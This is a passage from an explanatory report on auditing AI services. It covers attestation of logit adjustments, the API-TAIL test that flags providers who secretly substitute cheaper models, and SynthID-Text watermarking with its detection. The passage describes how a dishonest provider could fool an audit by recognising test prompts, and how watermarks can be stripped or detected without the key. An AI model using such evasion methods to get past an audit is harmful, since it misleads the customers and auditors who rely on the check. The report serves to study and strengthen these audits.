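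The third aid is attestation, in which secure hardware signs a record of what it ran. Camargo proposes that the record contain digital fingerprints of the weights, the rule for adjusting logits, the sampling settings and the serving code, together with the time. It should also log every change, because an operator can alter an adjustment the day after an audit without changing the model's name. Attestation can establish that the declared adjustment ran, but someone still has to judge whether that adjustment is fair.

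### Auditing with a copy of the weights

The strongest tests so far come from the related problem of detecting whether a company that sells access to an open-weight model secretly answers some requests with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) frames this as a statistical test of whether the provider's answers would be too unlikely if it were honest. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider may recognise unusual test questions and send them to the real model, so the questions should look like normal use.

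Detection is difficult because honest providers also adjust the outputs. They choose different temperatures and cut-offs, penalise repetition and add hidden instructions, often without documenting this. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to detect only substituted models and ignore such differences. Their auditor sends about 200 ordinary prompts, receives only text and scores each reply with a local copy of the advertised model.

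The score uses surprisal, which is −log p for a token of probability p. At each position, the local copy gives the actual token's surprisal and the average surprisal it would expect, which is the entropy. The auditor adds up the differences over the reply and divides by their standard deviation:

score = Σ(surprisal − entropy) / √(Σ variance)

If a reply's expected total surprisal is 100, with a standard deviation of 12, and its actual total is 142, its score is 3.5. The auditor then finds the single temperature that brings the sum of all the replies' scores closest to zero. This corrects for most changes that affect every reply. Replies from another model still stand out, so the auditor counts the scores above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings produce in local trials.

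The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary provider endpoints. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. Two older tests, adapted to the same list of honest settings, never detected the substitution on short replies. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

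The test largely missed one substitute, the previous release of the advertised model, served from its developer's own platform. When this model wrote long replies with default settings, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies coming from it.

These results partly support Camargo's conclusion and partly weaken it. In the test with short replies, the true temperature was 0.5, and the fitted temperature for honest replies averaged 0.498. An outsider who has the weights can therefore measure the temperature quite precisely from text alone, if nothing else has changed. But when an older model wrote 10% of the replies, the fitted temperature rose to 0.567, so part of the substitution looked like a higher temperature.

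The verdict also depends on which adjustments the auditor counts as honest. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and similar penalties out of their list, the test wrongly flagged the model developer's own service 26.9% of the time. Including the penalties reduced this to 3.5%. Another provider openly added its own hidden instructions, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. In both cases the test correctly detected a difference from the reference but could not identify its cause. *AgentProv* (2026) reports the same problem with text-based audits in general and proposes comparing models' tool choices instead of their text.

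Partial access to the probabilities may help much less than full access. When Mei and colleagues computed their scores from only the 20 most likely tokens, the most that many services return, detection on long replies fell from 69% to 8%. Most of the evidence was in tokens to which the advertised model gave very low probabilities.

All of this requires the weights. An outsider testing a closed model has no reference model to run and can only compare the service's current answers with its past answers or with the provider's description.

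### Watermarks

Text watermarking, which is already deployed, systematically changes token choice without readers noticing. The operator changes how tokens are picked so that someone with a secret key can later recognise the text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a method developed at Google DeepMind that changes only the sampling step, not training.

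In the simplest version, the software uses the key and the last few tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 that looks random. It draws two candidate tokens from the model's distribution and keeps the one marked 1, or picks either if they tie. If the tokens marked 1 have a combined probability of G, this rule multiplies each marked token's probability by 2 − G and every other token's by 1 − G. With G = 0.5, this is equivalent to adding log 3, or 1.10, to the marked tokens' logits.

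In the photograph example, the original probabilities are 0.665 for "cat", 0.245 for "dog" and 0.090 for "rabbit". The probability of "dog" rises to 0.430 if only "dog" has a 1, and falls to 0.082 if only "cat" does. Averaged over all possible assignments, the rule leaves each output's probability unchanged, so an audit based on surprisal should hardly detect it.

The detector uses the key to count the ones. Ordinary text should have about 50%. A single round of this rule can raise the share to at most 75%, and the full method runs several rounds. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, both candidates are usually the same, so the watermark adds almost no signal. If the share is only 55%, the count in a 100-token text is one standard deviation above the count expected in ordinary text, which is almost no evidence of a watermark. In a 1,000-token text, it is 3.2 standard deviations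 above.

Dathathri and colleagues compared user feedback on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, with and without the watermark, and found no loss of quality. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Anthropic has announced that its models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, but has not disclosed the settings.

Someone without the key may still be able to detect a watermark, because the same few preceding tokens always favour the same next tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* reports that Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) detected SynthID-Text this way on models they had watermarked themselves. They found no watermark on commercial services, none of which said at the time that it used one.

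Like any other logit control, a watermark of this kind depends on the serving software. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company can add one to the text it serves, but people who run open weights themselves can leave it out. Paraphrasing can also erase a watermark, although some watermarks survive when someone trains a new model on the text, as Wang and colleagues note.

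*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) compared watermarked and ordinary answers from two open models to 500 questions. Perplexity changed by 0.3%. A judge called most pairs a tie, and the watermarked answers' overall win rate was 50.1% for one model and 51.5% for the other. On another measure, Llama scored 60.7% with the watermark and 63.8% without it, a small but statistically reliable loss. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on commercial services because customers cannot switch the watermark off and no provider has released matching answers with and without it.
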